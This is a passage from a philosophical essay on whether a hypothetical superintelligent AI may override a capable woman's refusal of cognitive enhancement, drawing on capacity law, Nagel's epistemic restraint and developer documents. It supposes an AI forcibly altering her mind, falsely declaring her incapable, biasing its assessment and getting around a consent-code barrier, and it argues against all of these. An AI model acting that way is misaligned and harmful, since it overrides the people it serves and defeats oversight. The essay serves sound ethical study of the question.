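An assessor can avoid the circle if the threshold is fixed before anyone looks at the choice. Legislators or judges first settle which abilities a decision of this kind requires, and how much of each. An assessor then finds out whether Ada has them. If she does, she has capacity, and that gives her authority over the decision. Nobody needs to know what she has decided before then, and the assessor can show that she has capacity without assuming that she has authority.

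The threshold for capacity should be one that a person can meet whichever way she decides. Fixing the threshold in advance does not guarantee this. A statute might require people to be able to "appreciate the value of a better mind", and an assessor might then fail everybody who did not want one. That requirement would be an outcome test even though Parliament had fixed it in advance.

An assessor also cannot always finish testing a person's capacity before they choose. Miss MB, who refused the anaesthetic for her caesarean, might have passed any test of her abilities a week earlier, because panic overwhelmed her only when she faced the needle or the mask. The AI should be able to test Ada again if something similar happens, but it should look for panic that stops her from thinking and hold her to the same threshold as before.

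### Overriding capable people openly

A hard paternalist can justify overriding Ada's choice without finding her incapable. The philosopher Sarah Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that people make so many predictable errors that governments should sometimes stop capable adults from harming themselves, for instance by banning cigarettes. She wants such laws to serve people's own long-term aims without imposing unreasonable burdens. Jason Hanna's *In Our Best Interest* (2018) defends intervention more broadly, arguing that it is permissible whenever it serves the person's best interest without wronging anybody else.

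Conly's argument would not clearly support forcing the enhancement on Ada. If she wants above all to keep her mind as it is, refusing achieves her aim, unlike smoking for someone who wants to live to ninety. Operating on someone who objects also goes further than stopping shops from selling cigarettes. The memory-only case fits Conly's argument better, because Ada's refusal there frustrates everything she wants. Hanna's principle could apply in either case, provided the enhancement would still be in Ada's best interest after the AI had accounted for the distress and loss of trust that force would cause.

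Open hard paternalism is more candid than a doubtful finding of incapacity. An AI that told Ada, "You are able to decide this, but I am overruling you because the harm is too great," would be giving its real reason. She could argue about the size of the harm, or about whether any harm could justify overruling her. If it told her she was unable to decide, she would have to defend her ability to decide when the dispute was about her choice. People might also trust her less with other decisions.

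Being open about overruling capable people also benefits the public. If legislators want AIs to have that power, they can debate it, limit it to certain harms and repeal it if it goes wrong. This is harder if assessors exercise the power by stretching the meaning of "incapable", and the stretched meaning could also be used against hospital patients who want to go home.

On the other hand, an assessor who has to find incapacity before intervening must look for a defect in how the person decides, and may not find one. A hard paternalist needs only a large enough benefit, and a superintelligent AI might find large benefits in reorganising almost anybody's life. Openly allowing hard paternalism could therefore lead to much more interference than occasional dishonest findings of incapacity do. This is a reason to deny the AI any power to override competent people's choices for their own good,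 including by falsely finding them incapable.

### Enhancement as a gain in autonomy

The AI can also appeal to autonomy itself. Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu (2014), in *Autonomy and enhancement*, observe that many mainstream accounts of autonomy require the ability to reason. Cognitive enhancement could improve that ability and so make people more autonomous. They conclude that anyone who worries about autonomy should welcome such enhancements. The AI might add that if Ada's friends care about her autonomy, they should want her to have more of it.

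This is a good reason for Ada to accept. She might see through bad arguments more easily, notice options she now misses, and depend less on experts, including the AI. *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy* reports Juth's related argument that people need abilities to carry out their plans, so greater abilities can help them carry out more plans.

Increasing Ada's autonomy is not a good reason to force the enhancement on her. "Autonomy" can mean an ability that a person has more or less of, or the right to decide. The enhancement would increase Ada's ability, but she already has the right, and on Feinberg's view being cleverer would not give her more of it. Groll similarly distinguishes autonomy as part of a person's good, which others can promote, from autonomy as a right, which they have to respect. An AI that enhanced Ada against her will would promote that part of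 her good by violating her right.

It also matters whether the person has refused, as Ada did when she was asked. According to *Enhancement, Autonomy, and the Limits of Beneficence*, Schaefer and his colleagues think that the value of autonomy supports some enhancements that parents would choose for their future children. A future child has not refused anything, so the parents may have to go by what would be good for the child. Even then, according to the article, control over another person's body and mind threatens to overstep the boundary between persons.

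The AI could compare Ada with someone who sells himself into slavery. Mill thought the law should not enforce such a contract, because the man would be using his freedom to give up his freedom. Ada may likewise be using her autonomy to stay less autonomous. But unlike the would-be slave, she keeps her later choices, and may be able to accept the enhancement next year. Also, a court can leave the man free just by declining to enforce the contract, whereas overriding Ada's refusal would mean altering her brain.

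A cleverer proposal is to enhance Ada for a day and let the enhanced Ada decide whether to continue, since she would be the better reasoner. Feinberg would similarly let a policeman hold a man back from a dangerous bridge while finding out whether he knows about the danger. But the man is the same when the policeman lets go of him, whereas the AI would have changed Ada to get a different answer. Also, if the enhanced Ada should decide because she reasons better, a doubly enhanced Ada should overrule her, and nobody's decision would ever be final. A fixed threshold avoids this because it requires only that a person reason well enough.

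The argument from autonomy is much stronger for people below the threshold. Carl lacks the capacity to decide about his feeding tube. If a safe enhancement would clear his confusion, whoever decides for him would have a strong reason to choose it, since it would give Carl the authority that Bob already has. His doctor would then have to ask him about the tube again, and he might still refuse.

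## Assessors that deliberately set aside what they know

The AI could also protect Ada's choice by following a rule that limits how it uses its own beliefs. It would remain 99% sure that refusing the enhancement will harm her, and would tell her so, but it would not count that belief as evidence when judging whether she has capacity. This is epistemic restraint, which means deliberately not basing a certain kind of decision about others on a belief one holds, even if the belief is well justified.

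A teacher who marks anonymous exam scripts may recognise her best pupil's handwriting. The pupil's record is good evidence that he meant the right thing by an ambiguous answer, but she should mark only what he wrote. She can do this without pretending not to know whose script it is.

Restraint could be appropriate for an AI that rejects value pluralism and sees no special authority in Ada's will, but it would still need a reason to ignore something it knows.

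### Nagel's argument for restraint

The philosopher Thomas Nagel (1987), in *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, defended what he called "epistemological restraint" in politics. He wanted to explain how devout people could support religious toleration without doubting their religion. He argued that a belief must meet a higher standard of justification if people use it to justify force than if they only live by it.

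Nagel imagined a Catholic who could describe a law against Protestant worship as saving Protestants from damnation, as promoting the true faith, or as stopping Protestants from practising their religion. He thought she should judge the law under the last description, because both sides can agree that this is what the law does, and both value the freedom to practise a religion. Similarly, the AI could describe forced enhancement as giving Ada a better life or as altering her mind against her will. Ada might dispute that the life would be better, but neither she nor the AI could dispute that her mind was being altered against her will.

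Nagel set two conditions for relying on a disputed belief to justify force. People must be able to show others the basis of the belief, so that the others "have what you have" and can judge for themselves. A religious vision fails this condition, because describing it to someone does not give them the vision. People must also expect there to be an explanation of why those who disagree are wrong, such as missing evidence or a mistake in an argument. Saying only that they fail to see the truth is circular.

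An AI that called Ada's reasoning faulty just because she rejects its forecast would fail this second condition.

But Nagel's conditions still allow the AI to use a forecast that it can support, because it can publish its data and track record, and other people can check whether its predictions come true. In a footnote, Nagel suggested that restraint might extend to "exceptionally subtle and difficult forms of reasoning" whose results nobody can test in any other way. A forecast that no human could follow might fall into this category if the AI had no record, but not if thousands of similar forecasts had proved correct. The AI's evaluation that a life of scientific discovery is better for Ada than one with her choir is much more like a religious conviction. Nagel's argument therefore gives the AI more reason to set aside its values than its knowledge.

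He also accepted paternalism towards people who are "radically misinformed" about the likely results of their actions. Ada hardly fits this description once she has heard the forecast, although the AI might say that disbelieving such a reliable forecast leaves her just as misinformed.

### Objections and later defences

Joseph Raz and the political philosopher Brian Barry thought Nagel's position was unstable. Althorpe (2019) summarises their objections in *The Burden of Total Experience and Epistemic Abstinence*. If my reasons justify my belief, they should justify it for other people too. And if my reasons are too weak for me to impose the belief on others, perhaps I should be less confident of it myself.

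According to Price's *Epistemological Restraint—Revisited* (2000), Nagel later rejected his own argument, partly because it assumes this difference between private and public standards. Price nevertheless defended the difference as coherent, and argued that a liberal state can be neutral between ideas of the good life without anyone having to become a sceptic.

Althorpe's own defence relies on the fact that people cannot fully communicate their experience, and no longer on the higher public standard. Someone who grew up poor may care most about poverty, and someone who spent her childhood camping may care most about the environment, even if they agree on all the statistics. Each can remain confident in her own view while recognising that the other has not had the experiences behind it. Two meteorologists who disagree about Sunday's weather are different because they are interpreting the same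 messy data.

The AI's advantage over Ada is mostly like that of a better meteorologist, so Althorpe's argument gives it little reason to set its forecast aside. The argument still helps Ada, because she may be unable to put into words what years of singing with the same friends have meant to her, and the AI should not assume that whatever she can't explain is unimportant.

A superintelligent AI would also be exempt from the modesty that Leland and van Wietmarschen (2012) ask of citizens in *Reasonableness, Intellectual Modesty, and Reciprocity in Political Justification*. They argue that citizens will keep their religious and philosophical views out of fundamental political decisions only if they believe that even the most capable reasoners disagree about those views. They would let citizens rely on complex scientific findings that experts accept, even if less capable people dispute them.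 The AI could likewise rely on its forecast of what the enhancement would do to Ada if every comparably able AI agreed with it.

Edenberg (2025), in *Disagreement, Public Reason, and Epistemic Abstinence*, offers an approach that suits a confident AI better. She separates how disagreement should affect a person's beliefs from how to treat people who disagree and how a political community should manage its disagreements. Political liberals want laws to rest on reasons that citizens with different worldviews can share. David Enoch had objected that their theories depend on controversial claims about knowledge that they don't defend. Edenberg replies that political liberals should take no position on how disagreement should affect each citizen's beliefs.

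If she is right, the AI can stay just as sure that Ada is mistaken, but it needs a moral or practical reason to keep that belief out of the assessment.

### Reasons not to use a reason

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Raz called reasons of this kind "exclusionary reasons", meaning reasons not to act on certain other reasons. His example is Ann, who must decide by the end of the evening whether to make an investment. She is exhausted after a long day and doesn't trust her judgment, so she turns the offer down without weighing its merits. Her tiredness is a reason not to decide on the merits that evening, rather than a drawback of the investment.

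Courts exclude relevant evidence in a similar way. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, an English court may not admit a confession that the police may have obtained by oppression, "notwithstanding that it may be true". American federal courts restrict what some facts may be used to prove. If a landlord mends the stairs after a tenant falls, the tenant cannot use the repair to prove negligence. But if the landlord denies that he controlled the stairs, the tenant may use the repair to prove that he did. One purpose of this rule is to avoid discouraging repairs.

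The AI could likewise use its forecast to advise Ada but not to assess her. It has three good reasons to do so. First, the forecast measures how unwise her refusal is, but it is almost no evidence of how she reached it. Second, assessors who are sure that someone is in danger tend to let that concern affect their judgment of the person's abilities, as KK's assessors did when she wanted to return to her bungalow. Third, if Ada knew that admitting doubt or confusion could lose her the right to decide, she would tell the AI less, and it would give her worse advice.

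### Four rules for an AI

Legislators could turn these reasons into four rules:

- Whoever assesses capacity does not see what the person chose.
- People who accept an offer get the same scrutiny as people who refuse it.
- The threshold for capacity stays at ordinary human ability.
- The AI may warn people but may not override them.

To keep the choice hidden, one AI could advise Ada, making the forecast and explaining it, while another assessed her. Before she announced a decision, the assessor would ask her to describe both options, give the best reasons on each side and say what would change her mind. It would have to know what the adviser had told her to check that she understood it. But it would treat the forecast only as something Ada had heard, much as Nagel wanted believers to treat their convictions in political argument.

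This assessor would miss some real problems. In the version where the enhancement improves only Ada's memory, she wants everything it offers, and nothing seems odd until she refuses it. Miss MB's panic likewise became overwhelming only when the anaesthetic was in front of her. Somebody should therefore make a second, narrower check after the decision, to see whether the decision fits the aims Ada has already described and whether she shows signs of panic. A poor fit would lead to more questions, not a finding of incapacity.

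Equal scrutiny means Ada would have had the same interview if she had said yes. If the enhancement is irreversible, accepting it carelessly is at least as serious as refusing it carelessly, since she can reconsider a refusal next year. But testing everybody would be expensive, and it fits badly with the presumption in English law that people have capacity. Assessors could instead test a random sample of the same proportion, such as one in ten, from those who accept and those who refuse.

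Legislators could set the threshold by giving the interview to a large sample of unenhanced adults and choosing a pass mark that nearly all of them reach. Ada would pass if she reasoned about as well as they did. The pass mark would stay the same even if all her neighbours were later enhanced. If life became too complicated for people at that level, legislators could give them more help or openly change the mark, but the assessor could not raise it for Ada.

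The AI would be free to warn Ada that she is making a terrible mistake, show her the evidence, introduce her to people who have had the enhancement and ask her again next year. But it could not enhance her without her consent, even if it was sure that she lacked capacity. A court would have to decide whether she lacked capacity, using the assessor's evidence about how she reasons. Nagel similarly had no complaint against somebody who prayed for his soul, but he objected to anyone who would force him to go to church.

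### An example with 1,000 refusals

Suppose 1,000 people refuse the enhancement and 165 of them reasoned faultily, roughly the 17% from the earlier example of people with differing values. Suppose also, for now, that all 165 lack capacity. If the AI overrides everyone who refuses, it wrongs the 835 who reasoned soundly.

An assessor that doesn't see their choices could do much better. Suppose it catches 90% of the faulty reasoners and clears 95% of the sound ones:

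| Policy | Sound reasoners overridden | Faulty reasoners not protected |
|---|---|---|
| Override everyone who refuses | 835 | 0 |
| Override nobody | 0 | 165 |
| Override those who fail the test | about 42 | about 17 |

The best policy depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Compared with overriding everyone, the test spares about 793 sound reasoners but leaves about 17 faulty ones unprotected, so overriding everyone is better only if failing to protect one person is at least about 48 times as bad as wrongly overriding one. Compared with overriding nobody, the test protects about 148 people but wrongly overrides about 42, so it is better unless a wrongful override is more than about three and a half times as bad as a failure to protect.

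These figures make the test look better than it is, because they count all faulty reasoning as incapacity. If only one in ten of the faulty reasoners was unable to do better, about 15 of the 190 people who failed the test would lack capacity. Anyone who fails should therefore get a fuller assessment from someone else before their decision is overridden.

Equal scrutiny produces more false alarms. In the earlier example, 10,000 people received the offer and 8,485 accepted, of whom 250 had reasoned faultily. Testing everyone who accepted would catch 225 of the 250 but would also flag about 412 people who had reasoned soundly. A second, independent test of equal accuracy would reduce the 412 to about 21 and still catch about 203 of the faulty reasoners. Without the second test, equal scrutiny could do more harm than good.

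### Foreseeable harm, leaks and exceptions

An AI that sets aside what it knows allows harm that it could foresee and prevent. Some of the 17 people whom the test misses may lose a great deal, and so may many people who reason well but refuse because they lack the AI's information. A doctor accepts the same kind of harm when respecting a capable patient's refusal, as does a court when it excludes a true confession and lets a guilty person go free.

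This reply is less convincing when the stakes are very high. If the treatment prevented an early death instead of improving a memory, legislators might decide that a failure to protect was 48 times as bad as a wrongful override. They would then have a reason to let somebody openly override capable people in such cases, but not to make the capacity test harder to pass, since the people refusing would be no less able to decide.

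The AI's knowledge may affect the assessment even if the AI tries to ignore it. An AI that expects Ada to regret refusing might ask her twenty questions about memory and none about the choir. It might accept her first answer when she sounds enthusiastic but ask three more questions when she sounds doubtful. Even if nobody tells it her decision, a superintelligent assessor could probably guess it from her tone.

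Legislators could reduce these leaks by fixing the questions in advance and giving the assessor only a written transcript that omits any statement of Ada's decision. They could also use a less capable assessor, one worse at guessing. If it caught only 80% of the faulty reasoners and cleared 90% of the sound ones, it would miss 33 of the 165 and wrongly flag about 84 of the 835. That is twice as many mistakes of each kind, but still far fewer than if the AI overrode everybody. Superhuman insight may therefore be more useful in Ada's adviser than in her assessor.

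The rules would also give Ada little protection if the AI could suspend them whenever it thought the stakes were high enough, because it already believes she is making a very serious mistake. For the rules to work as exclusionary reasons, the AI has to set aside its estimate of the harm when it decides whether to keep them, as well as when it assesses Ada. Similarly, Ann's resolution would be useless if she could drop it whenever an investment looked attractive to her while she was tired.

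A rule can have exceptions without this weakness, provided that someone else decides when they apply. For example, a court could order a new assessment if Ada's family reported a sudden change in her behaviour. It would also help if the clinic's equipment required a consent code that only the patient could give, so that the AI had no practical means of enhancing anyone without it. A sufficiently capable AI might still get around this barrier, so its own commitment to the rule would matter too.

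### What AI developers have written

Developers have begun to publish how they want their AI models to treat users' choices. Anthropic released a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* calls it the final authority on how Anthropic wants Claude to be and to behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to respect the user's right to decide about things "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a software bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it the user's way. They also want Claude to care about a user's long-term wellbeing "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

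In Ada's case, this comes close to letting the assessor warn her but not override her decision. But Askell and Carlsmith list autonomy and wellbeing among several considerations for Claude to balance, and they generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. They make an exception when mistakes would be very costly, when the AI's own judgment might not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Deciding whether a person may refuse a change to her own brain seems to meet all three conditions, particularly if somebody is selling the enhancement.

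OpenAI has published a comparable document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* calls it a formal framework for model behaviour that covers, among other things, how models should "respect user freedom". *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, describes balancing users' autonomy against precautions to avoid facilitating harm or abuse. That balance concerns what a model should help people to do, but Ada is turning something down rather than asking the AI for anything.

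*Positive Alignment* (2026) discusses the conflict between a person's choices and her welfare more directly. Laukkonen, Krier and their colleagues, who include researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI systems to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They compare a good AI to a lawyer or doctor who knows more than the client and guides her, but leaves the final choice to her. They also want models to learn to "resist short-term preferences that conflict with users' stated long-term goals" when needed.

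In the memory-only case, Ada has said that she wants to learn scores faster and have more free evenings, so the AI could fairly point out that refusing frustrates her stated goals. If she had asked it in advance to argue with her whenever she avoided something new, it would have her permission to go further. Laukkonen and colleagues call this consented guidance, and contrast it with "technocratic imposition", where someone else defines a person's goals or enforces them on her behalf. The Ada who runs a choir has never said that she wants to be a biologist, so the AI would be imposing a goal on her if it pressed her to become one.

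However, Laukkonen and colleagues don't settle when an AI might constrain, redirect or resist a person's preferences for the sake of "implied or longer-term flourishing", or what should happen if its assessment contrasts starkly with what the person wants. They raise both questions but think such questions have no purely technical answer, and they don't propose a threshold. None of these passages, from the companies or the researchers, sets a capacity test for people who refuse an enhancement.

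### Persuasion instead of force

An AI that can persuade almost anyone hardly needs the power to override them. AI models are already persuasive. If a superintelligent AI could persuade 990 of the 1,000 refusers in an afternoon, a rule against overriding people would in practice affect only the other ten.

Legislators could require the AI to give Ada the best evidence on both sides, to use no technique it would be unwilling to explain to her afterwards, and to stop when she asks. She could also consult a second adviser that had nothing to gain from her answer. These limits would still let good evidence change her mind, as they should. But it would be hard to write a rule that separated good evidence from skilful presentation, since the AI has to present the evidence somehow.

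Ada might also hand the decision over without any pressure from the AI. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They used a tool that let them study patterns without reading users' conversations. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks:

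- The user might come to hold false beliefs about reality.
- The user might let the AI make moral judgments for her.
- The user might let the AI take over actions and decisions that depend on her values.

Over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings. Of the three severe risks, the risk of false beliefs was the most common, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis.

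Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health and wellness, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Ada's decision has more in common with these personal topics than with software.

These percentages measure only the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues point out that deferring is not always a problem, and Ada may be right to defer to an AI with an excellent record. In 0.048% of conversations they found evidence that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% that the user had acted against her own values. Some users had sent messages the AI wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates could be higher, because the researchers saw each conversation separately and people do not always come back to report a regret. The results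 also cover only one company's product, and the AI raters made some mistakes.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of positive ratings than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or adopted moral judgments that were not really theirs. But it was above average when users had adopted false beliefs, probably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

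Ada's satisfaction would therefore be a poor test of whether the AI had respected her choice. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores an AI's responses during training, on 360 prompts they designed to get an AI to take over. Choosing the responses it scored highest did not greatly change how often the AI took over. If developers want an AI that leaves the decision to Ada, they will probably have to train for that directly.
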